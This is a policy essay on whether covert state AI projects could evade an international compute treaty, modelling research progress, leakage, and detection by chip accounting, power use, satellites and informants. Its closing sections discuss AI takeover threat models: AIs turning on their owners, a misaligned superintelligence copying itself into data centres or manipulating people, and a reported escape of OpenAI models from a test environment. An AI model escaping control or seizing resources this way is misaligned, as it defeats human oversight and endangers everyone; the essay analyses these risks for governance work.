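However, a state's covert project with 500,000 H100e could perform 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP in about a minute, so it would be large enough for every scale-dependent method in the study to work. But its scale would not grow, so its existing methods would not become more valuable each year, and it would have to invent new methods or copy them. The study's evidence is also limited, because Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated from models with at most 29 million parameters, did not experiment with better data, and covered methods only up to 2023, before reinforcement learning became important.

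*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) supplies the main evidence on the other side. Barnett, who co-wrote the MIRI draft agreement, listed 36 innovations behind two open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the compute used in the original research on each. Researchers could have developed about half of them with no more than eight H100s. A colleague at MIRI interprets the same results to mean that about two-thirds used less computing power than 16 H100s, the draft's limit for unmonitored chips. About two-thirds also used less than 10^22 FLOP. By this measure, the draft's limits on chips would have stopped only about a third of the innovations.

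The transformer shows how both studies can be right. Its inventors used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on eight older chips, which together had less than a tenth of one H100's processing power. A treaty that limited researchers to 16 H100s would not have prevented the invention, but it might have prevented anyone from learning how valuable the transformer becomes in a much larger model. Barnett counted only the experiments in each published paper, leaving out failed attempts and later tests at scale. Barnett's list also excludes innovations that companies have kept secret and all innovations in post-training.

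Barnett also found that the compute used for innovations was rising about 2.5-fold a year. If the trend continued, a typical innovation in 2028 would take 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s. Limits that seem lax by 2020 standards could therefore soon restrict outside researchers a great deal, but they would restrict a large covert project much less. In a year, 500,000 H100e could run about 6,300 experiments of that size, and even 10,000 could run 130. Limits on legal chips would slow a state's covert project mainly by reducing the research it can copy.

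### Forecasts for a world with less compute

Whitfill and colleagues have made the most direct forecast of what happens when compute grows more slowly. They measure capability by METR's time horizon, the length of software task (in human working time) that an AI completes half the time. Both this horizon and OpenAI's research computing have grown exponentially for years. They assume that the horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods, A, and that efficiency improves through experiments. If E is the compute used for experiments, then

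growth rate of A = k × E^λ ÷ A^β,

where k is a constant, λ measures how much extra experiments help and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. When E grows exponentially, A settles into exponential growth too, at λ/β times the growth rate of E. In this model, halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the time horizon.

One paper uses OpenAI's own spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028, to forecast that AI able to do month-long tasks half the time will arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. As a check, the paper compares models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. A single slope relating compute to time horizon, the length of task a model can complete, fitted both fairly well, though the paper calls this evidence limited. The forecast assumes that compute is the only bottleneck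 in research, and would fail if AI researchers could make rapid progress without more experiments.

Their equation can also describe a treaty that stops the growth of research compute altogether. Progress then continues but is no longer exponential, and the time to a G-fold gain is

T = (G^β − 1) / (β × g),

where g is the growth rate at signing. The table assumes that methods are improving threefold a year at that point, that G is 200 and that the covert project gets every new method at once.

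| β | Gain in efficiency that halves the pace of research | Years to a 200-fold gain |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | Research never slows | 4.8 |
| 0.1 | About 1,000-fold | 6.4 |
| 0.25 | 16-fold | 10 |
| 0.5 | 4-fold | 24 |
| 1 | 2-fold | 181 |

The forecast by Whitfill and colleagues depends only on the ratio of λ to β, so it doesn't show which row is right. But the spread between rows is larger than any caused by disagreement about the number of hidden chips. With a β of 0.25, the simple formula's 4.8 years becomes a decade, even without a ban on research.

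A project that had to rely entirely on its own experiments would advance much more slowly. If λ were 0.5, having 200 times less compute would make its research 14 times slower, and its methods would improve by about 8% in the first year. A covert project's progress therefore depends heavily on what it learns from leaks.

### How much would leak?

One of Plan A's authors has estimated leakage under three policies. Under total research transparency, companies publish all training code and algorithms but keep model weights and some data secret. Under filtered transparency, selected researchers and auditors work behind a long-term air gap, cut off from outside networks, and may share only agreed safety information with outsiders. Algorithmic security uses the same air gap but allows almost no information out.

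The author assumes that half of progress comes from methods and data and half from training compute, whose benefits leak only if somebody steals the weights. Under total transparency, 67% of the methods and data and 10% of the weights leak, so the total is about 38%. (The author's table labels the 67% as the share "defended", but the totals work only if it is the share that leaks.)

The last two columns below use the catch-up model to show how long a covert project would take to become 200 times as efficient if it made no discoveries of its own and received the stated share of legal methods. That share is measured on a logarithmic scale.

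| Policy | Methods and data leaked | All progress leaked | Safety-relevant information that reaches the public | Years, if legal methods improve 3-fold a year | Years, if they improve 1.44-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | 67% | 38% | 90% | 7 | 22 |
| Filtered transparency | 47% | 24% | 40% | 10 | 31 |
| Algorithmic security | 14% | 7% | 0% | 34 | 103 |

Plan A chooses the first policy and tries to slow legal research, which corresponds to the 22 years in the top row. If regulators failed to slow it, the 22 years would fall to seven.

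These percentages are one person's judgement. Averages suit leaked methods better than leaked weights, because a 10% leak of weights probably means a one-in-ten chance that the project gets a complete model, which would save it years at once. The calculation also leaves out new methods that improve models the project already has. One commenter on Plan A objected that published techniques might make existing open-weight models dangerous without any theft.

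Some methods leak more easily than others. Anyone can copy a new network design from a paper. A huge library of training tasks is harder to reproduce, and so is software written for one kind of chip. Plan A would have regulators steer companies towards progress that spreads slowly.

The legal laboratories would also have to obey rules that a covert project could ignore. Under Plan A, the participating governments would decide which published algorithms are too dangerous to use. Forethought points out that a covert project could adopt all the forbidden ones immediately. If the legal laboratories had 200 times as much compute but used safer methods that were five times less efficient, their effective advantage would be a factor of 40.

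### Restricting chips or restricting research

Plan A raises legal capability by adding chips, partly to limit leaks. The extra chips also let developers use inefficient methods that are easier to monitor, such as models that reason in readable text. Forethought calculates from the planners' figures that the world's compute would grow about 100-fold between 2030 and 2033, and another 100-fold by 2040. A covert project that began with 200 times less compute than the legal frontier would have 20,000 times less by 2033. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, report the conclusion that a covert project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with legal projects. That seems right, though falling behind would not delay the covert project in reaching the 2029 frontier.

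The extra chips could also speed up the research that Plan A is meant to slow. In the model by Whitfill and colleagues, more compute for experiments means faster progress in methods, so regulators would have to restrain research while its main input grew 100-fold. The planners hoped compulsory publication would discourage companies from inventing things their rivals could copy, but it may also attract researchers, many of whom like to publish. According to a comment in the AI Futures Project discussion, one Plan A author has accepted that most of the slowdown in methods would have to come from regulation.

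The critic who would dismantle the chip industry doubts that regulators could control AI research. He imagines an Indian company that publishes too little about a method for making its model subtly smarter. The responsible American agency has 200 staff and is also handling complaints about biased models and a data centre's harm to ocean life. By the time it acts, three other developers have copied the method. He thinks regulating research could slow progress by a factor of two at most. In the catch-up model, with a twofold slowdown, a 500,000-chip project would take 9.6 years instead of 4.8.

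MIRI would restrict AI research as well as computing. Scher and colleagues argue that AI would keep improving through better algorithms even if nobody could do a large training run. Barnett, whose results support this argument, concludes that without other measures, only very tight limits on compute would slow innovation dramatically. The MIRI team's draft would ban some research but exempt narrow uses such as self-driving cars. However, the team acknowledges that it doesn't yet have a good working definition of restricted research, and inspectors can hardly enforce a ban until they know what it covers.

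Forethought leans towards stopping chip production and raising capability slowly through better software, which is nearly the opposite of Plan A. Its main concern is what happens if the treaty collapses. The planners estimate that each tenfold increase in compute would make a runaway advance about five times faster, so the growth in compute under Plan A would make one 25 times faster by 2033 and about 600 times faster by 2040. Forethought accepts that software would leak to covert projects. It suggests better security, methods that work only at very large scale, and designing permitted software to run badly on the chips a cheat is likely to have.

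Evidence from Gundlach and colleagues gives some support to the idea that some methods work only at scale. But such a method would be out of reach for a project with 500,000 H100e only if it offered little benefit below that size, and the known examples were already valuable at a tiny fraction of it. The need for scale would be a greater obstacle to a firm or a criminal group with a few thousand chips.

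Forethought also argues that starting with software keeps more options open. Governments that found software too dangerous could build more chips later, whereas those that had built too many chips would have to destroy valuable data centres and factories. This is true of chips, but governments could not take back any methods that leaked in the meantime.

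## What evidence would reveal a covert project?

A covert project that needs five to fifteen years to catch up with the old frontier has to stay secret for that long. It needs chips, electricity, money and people, any of which could reveal it. Treaty inspectors would probably depend on intelligence agencies to notice it first. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, uses tips from such agencies to find undeclared sites, and *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) says these tips appear to be irreplaceable.

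### Chips missing from the accounts

Governments could compare the number of chips that factories have sold with the number that inspectors find. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes how many chips can be traced through public records. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.1 million to China without identifying the owners, and the other 3.4 million belong to smaller or unknown owners. Finding the buildings that house the chips is harder, and Epoch AI has located buildings for only 15% of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work would leave about a million chips unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster.

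A million chips is 5% of the total. Governments would need accounts accurate to about 0.5% to notice 100,000 missing chips, and to 0.05% to notice 10,000. Manufacturers' confidential sales records might be accurate enough to reveal a gap of 100,000, but scrapped servers and clerical errors would probably hide a gap of 10,000. Somebody may also have falsified the count. In written testimony to a US congressional committee, the analyst Gregory Allen described smugglers who learned of a coming inspection, copied the serial numbers of servers they had already sent to China, and put them on other machines.

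Purchases made after signing would mainly expose a project that is still growing. The factory in the earlier example hid 83,000 H100e a year. Those chips would need about 6.6 million GB of fast memory each year, bought from the few companies that make it. A project that finished buying before the treaty could not be detected this way. Wasil and colleagues suggest checking customs data for imports that exceed what a country's declared sites need, but acknowledge that a cheating country could use older chips or make its own.

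At about $18,000 per H100e, 10,000 H100e would cost $180 million, 100,000 would cost $1.8 billion and 500,000 would cost $9 billion. Banks can notice even the smallest of these sums. Wasil and colleagues describe a case in which a bank's suspicious activity report exposed an international bribery scheme and led to the seizure of more than $100 million. A state could hide even the largest sum in its military budget, so financial monitoring would mostly catch firms and criminals.

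Public records occasionally reveal what investigators have missed. According to *China’s ambitious AI push faces supply roadblock in Nvidia chip haul*, Bloomberg found filings for a site in Xinjiang that was to hold a large number of restricted chips. More than a dozen people familiar with US smuggling investigations told Bloomberg they had not known of the plan. They also doubted that anyone could obtain so many chips, so the filings were evidence only of an intention. The Chinese military also publishes purchase requests. For *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick used thousands of them to study which chips it wants. A secret project would presumably avoid publishing its own requests, but its suppliers might be less careful.

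### Power, heat and satellite images

The table scales up two published figures. Koopmanschap and Barten give 10 megawatts (MW) for 10,000 H100e, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives 130 MW for 100,000. The last two columns follow Koopmanschap and Barten's ratings of each method, except in the bottom row, which is an extrapolation.

| H100e at one site | Power | Something that uses or produces as much | Visible from outside if nobody disguises it? | If somebody does? |
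|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 to 13 MW | Several hundred ordinary data centres | Yes, by satellite | Probably not |
| 100,000 | 100 to 130 MW | The reactors on some aircraft carriers | Yes, by satellite and in electricity records | Possibly |
| 500,000 | 500 to 650 MW | The largest US cryptocurrency mines | Yes | Probably |

Analysts recognise a data centre in satellite images mainly by its cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100e fits into a building of about 2,000 square metres but needs cooling towers or large chillers. Only 3% of American commercial buildings up to nine times that size have a cooling tower. A site with 1,000 H100e can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 H100e fit in a shipping container with ordinary air conditioning. Joshua Clymer's image classifier, which Koopmanschap and Barten rely on, found every data centre above 10 MW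 in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. The test was small, and nobody had tried to hide the buildings.

The 10 MW line is a limit on power, so it will correspond to more computing as chips become more efficient. If newer chips needed half as much electricity for the same processing, a site could hold 15,000 to 20,000 H100e before crossing it.

Electricity records can reveal a hidden data center because its load hardly changes between day and night. But refrigerated warehouses and cryptocurrency mines have the same pattern. The United States alone has 137 large cryptocurrency mines, with an average capacity of 75 MW. A cheat could also build next to a power station and take electricity before it reaches the public grid.

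A data center's heat is hard to suppress. Wasil and colleagues think infrared images are a promising way to detect it, but note that a cheat could pump the heat into a large body of water. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that a seabed site with 100,000 H100e is technically feasible under demanding conditions, and that heat sensors would probably find it only in very shallow or calm water. The best time to look for such a site is during construction, because few companies make suitable pressure vessels and the ships that lay power cables broadcast their positions. An underground site would be easier to maintain than an underwater one, and its builders could pass off the digging as mining.

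Satellite operators keep their old images, so analysts could check them for construction in the years before the treaty. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared images of data centres in Memphis and the United Arab Emirates with what the companies had announced, and found that official timelines and permits were unreliable on their own.

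Spreading the chips out makes each site harder to detect but gives investigators more sites to find. Suppose a cheat divides 500,000 H100e among 50 sites, each with only a 5% chance of discovery. If those chances are independent, investigators have a 92% chance of finding at least one site. They may not recognise it as part of a larger project, but its staff and delivery records could lead them to the others.

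### People who might talk

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* examines 28 ways to enforce a research ban and concludes that whistleblowers and intelligence gathering would probably be the most effective against covert projects. It also argues that AI research is harder to detect than a weapons programme, because its only easy-to-spot inputs are chips and data centres, and it needs relatively few of them.

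Intelligence agencies would intercept the communications of AI developers, chip suppliers and data centres. A competent state would keep its project off public networks, so careless contractors or relatives are more likely to expose it than its scientists are. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, argues that AI will make technical collection cheap but fill it with noise and disinformation, making human sources more valuable.

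How much a project has to fear from whistleblowers depends on the size of its staff rather than the number of chips. If each of n people has a chance p of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

A project with 1,000 staff would have a 20% chance of exposure each year if each person had a 1-in-4,500 chance of reporting it that year. With 200 staff, each person would need a 1-in-900 chance to produce the same risk of exposure. This calculation assumes that people decide independently and know what they are working on, but a careful state would ensure that few of them know.

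Rewards might raise p. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. An engineer at a secret Chinese or American site would risk prison or worse, so *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests offering asylum to informants and their families. Wasil and colleagues would have inspectors regularly meet employees in person, because a government could otherwise block anyone who tried to make contact. The Chemical Weapons Convention already allows inspectors to interview staff. A reliable lie detector would make interviews more useful, but researchers have not shown that polygraphs are reliable for screening.

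### Researchers who disappear

MIRI's case for catching covert projects relies heavily on talent being scarce. A member of its team estimates that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and thinks a few hundred of them are critical. He guesses that losing the 500 most important would cut the rate of algorithmic progress to about a third, which matches the slower rate in the catch-up model. He calls this an uncertain gut estimate, but nobody has a better one. If he is right, intelligence agencies could learn a great deal by checking where those 500 people work.

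In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, concluded that the work had become secret, and wrote to Stalin. A similar clue might reveal a covert project under Plan A, which requires open publication, because a well-known researcher who stopped publishing would stand out. Under the MIRI draft, everyone in the field would stop publishing at once, so inspectors would have to use interviews and employment records to check whether people had really changed jobs.

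A state could also recruit people who are not on any list. Able students can become experts within a few years, and a halt might last for decades. Even if all 500 obeyed, the guess implies that the others would keep making progress at a third of the old rate. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* predicts that legal penalties would discourage most of them, and informally estimates that total effort would fall to 1–10% of its earlier level. That may hold for people who have to break their own country's laws, but a government that ran a secret project would exempt its employees and could tell them the work was their patriotic duty.

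The argument also weakens as AI does more of the research. Once a model can run experiments without expert supervision, a project would need only chips, the model and a few trusted technicians. Intelligence agencies would have few people to recruit as sources, and no researchers would leave universities in a way that attracted attention.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

Outsiders whom a company lets in to check its safety work might also notice a secret project, since they may see material that the public can't. For its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR read a draft of Anthropic's internal review and five passages missing from the public version of the company's report. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen of METR's questions. METR tried to mark the conclusions that depended on evidence its readers couldn't see, so the public learned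 that such evidence existed but couldn't check it.

Evaluators who worked inside a company might notice that a team had moved to an unnamed building, or that a large block of chips was never available. But if they were there only at the company's invitation, they would have no right to search that building, and the company would call the location and purpose of any secret chips confidential. A treaty could let evaluators report suspected violations to inspectors without the company's approval. One model is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear plant since 1978. Evaluators inside a company would do little to reveal a state project on a military base that employs nobody from the company.

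### Capabilities nobody can explain

If the treaty freezes methods and training compute, new models should stop improving. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* therefore proposes independently testing every model that authorities can obtain and investigating any unexpected improvement. This could expose a project of any size, including one that had found an efficient method using a few hundred chips.

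A model's capabilities can reveal a covert project only if the project lets somebody see the model or what it does. A government might notice cyberattacks that no legal model could carry out, but by then the project has already succeeded. Such evidence is also ambiguous, because developers can't reliably predict how capable a model will be from the compute and methods behind it. A clever user might have obtained better results from an old model by letting it reason for longer.

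### How much a signal should change our minds

Suppose that analysts think there is a 10% chance that a country has a covert project. A real project has an 80% chance of producing some signal, and an honest country has a 5% chance of producing a false one. These figures are only illustrative. In 1,000 such cases, 100 countries would have projects and 80 of those would show the signal. Another 45 signals would come from the 900 honest countries. The probability that a signal is real is therefore

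80 ÷ (80 + 45) = 64%.

Of the 875 countries that showed no evidence of a covert project, 20 would have one, so finding no evidence lowers the probability of a project to 2.3%. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Initial probability | Chance that a real project shows a signal | False-alarm rate | Probability after a signal | Probability after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
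| 10% | 80% | 5% | 64% | 2.3% |
| 1% | 80% | 5% | 14% | 0.2% |
| 30% | 80% | 5% | 87% | 8.3% |
| 10% | 20% | 5% | 31% | 8.6% |
| 10% | 80% | 20% | 31% | 2.7% |

The fourth row is the most relevant to small or well-hidden projects. If satellites and informants would reveal a 10,000-chip site only one time in five, finding nothing gives little reassurance that no such site exists. For the same reason, the IAEA does not report that a country is free of undeclared sites if that country has only the basic inspection agreement, which gives inspectors very limited means to look for them.

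Follow-up can provide stronger evidence than the first alarm. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* recommends using cheap methods with many false alarms to pick out suspicious places, then expensive, reliable methods to check them. Suppose an inspection would detect a real project 90% of the time and wrongly report one 1% of the time. A positive result would raise the probability of a covert project from 64% to over 99%. A negative result would lower it to 15%, still above the 10% before the alarm, which an honest government that had allowed the inspection might reasonably find unfair.

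Such visits would need a right to inspect suspected sites at short notice. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its members that right, and the inspected country may not refuse, but no member has ever used that right.

A second signal that was independent of the first and equally strong would raise the probability of a covert project from 64% to 97%. If both signals came from the same informant, the second would add nothing and the probability should stay at 64%.

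The initial probability is the hardest number to justify, partly because it depends on the others. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) describes how states that want nuclear weapons adapt to the chance of detection. They hide a programme when they think they can avoid detection. When detection is strong, they tend to build up civilian expertise and postpone the decision. They rush ahead openly when urgency outweighs the fear of discovery. Better detection should therefore reduce the number of covert AI projects and encourage states to stockpile chips and talent legally.

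### How long could it stay secret?

The longer a hidden project runs, the more chances investigators have to find it. If the chance of discovery is a constant d each year, the project's chance of staying hidden for T years is (1 − d)^T. At 20% a year, this is 0.8^10, or about 11%, after ten years. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) also relies on longer observation, but inside declared sites, where power readings that are inconclusive over five minutes can reveal forbidden training over a longer run.

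| Yearly chance of discovery | Still secret after 5 years | After 10 years | After 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77% | 60% | 46% |
| 10% | 59% | 35% | 21% |
| 20% | 33% | 11% | 4% |
| 40% | 8% | 0.6% | 0.05% |

Detection and slower research reinforce each other, because a project that takes longer is more likely to be discovered before it finishes. If the chance of discovery is 20% a year, the 500,000 H100e project in the catch-up model would have a 34% chance of staying secret for the 4.8 years it needs at the faster rate of progress, and a 4% chance of staying secret for the 14.5 years it needs at the slower rate.

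Assuming a constant yearly chance of discovery is probably too optimistic. Some projects are badly hidden and others very well hidden, and the ones that stay secret for years are mostly the well-hidden ones. If half of all projects had a 40% yearly chance of discovery and half had 2%, the average in the first year would be 21%, almost the same as before, but 41% of the projects would still be secret after ten years. A project that has stayed secret for five years is therefore less likely to be discovered in the next five than a constant chance would imply.

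One of Plan A's authors thinks it very likely that investigators would detect a covert project as large as the scenario's (500,000 H100e). He adds that by 2040 in the scenario, lie detectors and better verification have made everyone very confident that no such project exists. Lie detectors that good don't exist yet, so it would be unwise to rely on them in the first few years of a treaty.

### Three historical tests

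The Soviet Union learned of British and American work on an atomic bomb in 1941, before the Manhattan Project had formally begun, and later had several informants inside the project. *Nuclear espionage and AI governance* finds that most of these spies acted out of ideology. The project was hard to secure because it employed over 100,000 people, couldn't be selective about whom it hired in the middle of a war, and split responsibility for security among several agencies. An AI project could be far smaller and screen its staff more carefully, but some AI researchers hold strong views about the dangers of their work, and these views might motivate them to talk, as ideology motivated most of the atomic spies.

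The Soviet biological weapons programme is the most worrying precedent. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the treaty banning such weapons, and soon afterwards it greatly expanded its secret work on them, largely through a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. American officials suspected the cause, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat and outsiders could not prove otherwise. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected in 1989.

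If the programme had faced a 20% chance of discovery each year, it would have had a 4% chance of lasting those 15 years. Its survival also suggests much greater loyalty than was assumed in the whistleblower example. If it employed 20,000 people on average, a conservative figure, one decisive defection in 15 years is one per 300,000 person-years, almost 70 times rarer than the one in 4,500 used in that example. Many of the staff knew only their own part of the work, and leaving the country was almost impossible.

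Counting the Manhattan Project as one year of secrecy and the Soviet programme as 15 gives two discoveries in 16 years, or 12.5% a year. At that rate, a project would have a 26% chance of staying secret for a decade. Two famous cases can't establish a rate, and undiscovered programmes are missing from the record, but these cases suggest that assuming a 20% annual discovery rate is optimistic for a disciplined state.

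In 2003, the United States and Britain invaded Iraq after claiming that it had chemical and biological weapons. Iraq had destroyed its stocks in 1991 but lacked complete records of what it had destroyed. It had also concealed weapons before, so the initial suspicion was reasonable. American officials relied heavily on one defector, known as Curveball, who had invented his account of mobile biological laboratories. Several intelligence reports repeated his claims, which made them appear to come from several sources. UN inspectors who had returned in late 2002 found no stockpiles, but American officials gave their findings little weight.

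A treaty on chips could easily lead to a similar mistake. If an honest country has a 5% chance of a false alarm each year, it has a 40% chance of at least one over ten years. China may also be unable to document what happened to chips that private companies smuggled in, just as Iraq could not document that it had destroyed its weapons.

In other ways, chips differ from the weapons in all three cases. They come from a handful of factories, and their owners can't grow more from a sample, as biologists can with bacteria, so a count made early would remain useful. A large cluster also uses far more electricity than a biological laboratory. But nuclear work leaves traces of uranium or plutonium that inspectors can find on a wall years later, whereas a data centre's operators can erase its storage in hours and drive the chips away, leaving only the building and its power supply. Chips are also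 ordinary commercial goods, so finding them doesn't show what they were for.

### A supervised shadow project

A government that found no covert project would still want to know what an undiscovered one might have achieved. Under a halt, this would become harder to estimate each year, because no legal laboratory would be testing what the latest methods can do. Some readers of the MIRI draft have therefore proposed a shadow project, in which international authorities would give a closely supervised team as many chips as they think a covert project has and see how far the team gets.

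If the team matched the old frontier with 100,000 H100e in four years, governments would know that they had to find smaller caches or end the halt sooner. Testers would also learn from the result which capabilities to look for. The member of the MIRI team who discusses the proposal takes no firm position on it. At one point he compares it to hiring hackers to attack one's own systems, but at other times he thinks it resembles chasing a ghost off a cliff.

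His main objection is that the shadow project would have to build what the treaty forbids. If supervisors could keep such a system safe, the halt would hardly be necessary. A successful team would also create new methods and model weights, and a real covert project would have the strongest motive to steal them. Both governments would presumably insist on taking part, so each would learn the methods and could use them if the treaty collapsed.

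The findings might also be misleading. The authorities would have to guess how many chips the covert project has, and a single team might not find the same ideas as that project. If the shadow project failed, governments might relax too soon. If it succeeded, governments might suspect that their rivals had done the same and rush to build their own.

A smaller version would avoid some of these problems. A team could use small models to measure how quickly methods improve, which is the most important unknown in the catch-up model, and stop well short of the frontier. But small experiments could lead the team to underestimate what the covert project has learned from methods that work best at scale. The team would also still need to protect its discoveries, since a method that works on a small model may be all that a cheat with 500,000 chips is missing.

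## How much would an undetected project matter?

A covert project with 100,000 H100e is quite possible, since Epoch AI describes two alleged smuggling networks, each larger than that. If such a project went undetected, the harm it could do would depend heavily on what the treaty let everyone else build.

### The same chips under two treaties

In the AI Futures Project discussion, a Plan A author argues that 100,000 hidden GPUs would give a country little advantage under Plan A, because legal AI would keep advancing, but might give it a large one after a long halt. The author uses the imagined world without a chip industry as an example. There, a covert project's methods become 10 to 100 times as efficient by 2040, while talks on restarting AI safely drag on and seem unlikely to succeed. The project is then a few years from automating AI research, and superintelligence would probably follow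 a few years later. The author doesn't think it's obvious that this would happen.

The table compares the two kinds of treaty after ten years. It assumes that no hidden chips fail and that legal research used 100 million H100e at the start, so the hidden stock begins at 0.1% of that. For Plan A, it uses Forethought's calculation that the world's compute would grow about 10,000-fold by 2040.

| Treaty | Growth in legal compute | Gain in the covert project's methods | Covert project's effective compute, compared with the legal frontier |
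|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 10,000-fold | Same as the legal projects' gain | One ten-millionth |
| Halt, with very slow research | None | 10-fold | 1% |
| Halt, with slow research | None | 100-fold | 10% |
| Halt on training, with research at the historical rate | None | 59,000-fold | 59 times |

The Plan A row overstates the legal side's strength. In the mid-2030s, Plan A would hold legal models at about the level of the best human experts. Extra legal chips would then run more copies of those models, while a covert project could build better ones. But governments that discovered such a project could raise their own limit on model capability and use chips they already had. If they had dismantled the chip industry, they might need 10 to 20 years to rebuild it.

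A halt would also slow the cheat, who would have fewer chips to steal and few new methods to copy. If the project's methods improved 100-fold each decade, 100,000 chips would match the old frontier after 15 years, or after 19 if a tenth of the chips failed each year. If methods improved only tenfold each decade, the project would need 30 years without failures. With failures it would need 55, but only about 300 chips would be left by then, so in practice it would never get there. Supporters of Plan S hope to gain more than 25 years. On these assumptions, a project with failing chips would match the old frontier about six years before the 25-year mark at the faster rate of improvement, and at the slower rate it would not match it by then even without failures.

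The critic who favours dismantling the industry thinks Plan A is the more vulnerable treaty, because it would fill the world with chips, robots and drones worth seizing. A covert system smarter than any legal one could help its owner move a few per cent of the legal chips to places that rivals could not easily bomb, then connect itself to them and to an existing army of robots and drones. If there were 2 billion legal chips, 2% of them would be 40 million, or 400 times the hidden stock. After a halt, the owner would have to build the extra chips, robots and drones from almost nothing.

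Both arguments seem right, but about different kinds of cheater. Plan A protects better against a cheater who must outcompete legal AI, while a halt protects better against one who needs other people's chips and factories.

### How likely the planners think it is

One of Plan A's authors estimates a 20% risk that, within ten years, a covert project would overtake the legal projects or get far enough along to force them to react. The same author says a colleague put the chance of the deal breaking down or seriously declining in that time at about 50%. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, quotes the planners' figure as 48%. These are personal judgements, and the extra precision of 48% means little.

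The 20% estimate reflects both the means a cheat would have and the obstacles to success. A cheat would have access to published methods and could probably divert about 0.5% of the world's compute, but perhaps neither side would attempt a large project, and regulators would be trying to slow progress in methods. If the chance of an attempt were 50%, a 20% risk would mean that two in five attempts came close to success. That seems high, given another planner's view that investigators would very likely detect a project with 500,000 chips. The estimate is easier to defend if it includes projects that investigators discover too late to stop, which the legal side must then rush to beat.

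The author regards breakdown as the greater danger, even though its outcome would be slightly better, by a factor of about 1.3. Suppose that a successful treaty is worth 1, and a world in which a covert project wins is worth 0.2. A breakdown would then be worth 0.26. The expected losses are

covert project: 0.2 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.16

breakdown: 0.5 × (1 − 0.26) = 0.37.

The value of 0.2 is only illustrative. But breakdown remains the larger loss unless a covert project's victory is worth more than two-thirds as much as a successful treaty, in which case neither danger would be very serious.

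The two risks also overlap, because the discovery of a covert project could end the treaty. The chance of avoiding both for ten years would be 30% if the two never occurred together, and 50% if every serious covert project also caused a breakdown.

The longer a treaty has to last, the more likely it is to fail. A 50% risk of failure over ten years is equivalent to 6.7% a year, and at that rate the risk over 25 years is 82%. This growing risk is the author's main reason for preferring Plan A to a long halt. However, the yearly risk might fall as governments got used to the treaty. The critic who wants to dismantle the industry hopes that relations between the great powers could improve over a century as much as relations within Europe have since 1926. If the treaty did collapse, the years needed to rebuild the factories would also give governments time to revive it.

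### From a better model to power

A covert project that built the world's best AI would not automatically gain power over other countries. The AI would have to work reliably on real tasks, and its owners would have to keep it under control. They would then have to turn its abilities into military or economic strength before other governments noticed and responded.

Controlling its own AIs may be the hardest part of a covert project. In the interview that Rodriguez and Cox summarise, Daniel Kokotajlo says a country's nuclear weapons are very unlikely to explode on their owner, but that under current conditions its AIs would more likely than not turn on it. A covert team would probably have fewer people checking its work than a legal laboratory, and no outside evaluators.

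Rivals would still be in danger if the owners lost control of their AI. Scher and colleagues consider this the gravest danger, because a sufficiently capable AI might permanently disempower humanity, either deliberately, to stop people from building competing AIs, or as a side effect of pursuing other goals. To illustrate with invented probabilities, suppose that a working superintelligence escapes its owners' control half the time, and that owners who keep control have a 40% chance of gaining a decisive advantage. One project in five would then end in the owners' dominance, and one in two would end in loss of control. The difficulty of controlling AI is therefore reassuring only to somebody who worries solely about a rival's dominance.

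A hidden stock would also be too small to transform a national economy. At the higher of the measured rates, 100,000 H100e could run 2.3 million AI workers at once. That would be a huge research staff, but under 1% of a national workforce of several hundred million. To become much richer or better armed, the owners would need more chips, robots and factories. The critic expects rivals to see that construction and bomb it, especially if the world otherwise had no advanced computing or robotics.

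Economic growth would take time to change the balance of power. *Introducing Plan A* gives the example of one country growing at 150% a year and its rival at 100%. If the two economies started equal, the first would be about nine times the size of the second after ten years. But after three years it would be only about twice the size, even though no large economy has ever come close to growing that fast. Rivals would have plenty of evidence that something had changed, though they might not know what to do about it.

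The main objection is that a capable enough AI might need very little visible industry. Cyberattacks don't require factories, and the OpenAI models that broke out of their test environment in July 2026 did so without robots. A misaligned superintelligence might copy itself into legal data centres or persuade people to do its physical work. The critic accepts that his argument would fail if an AI could build an invincible army of microscopic robots in a basement.

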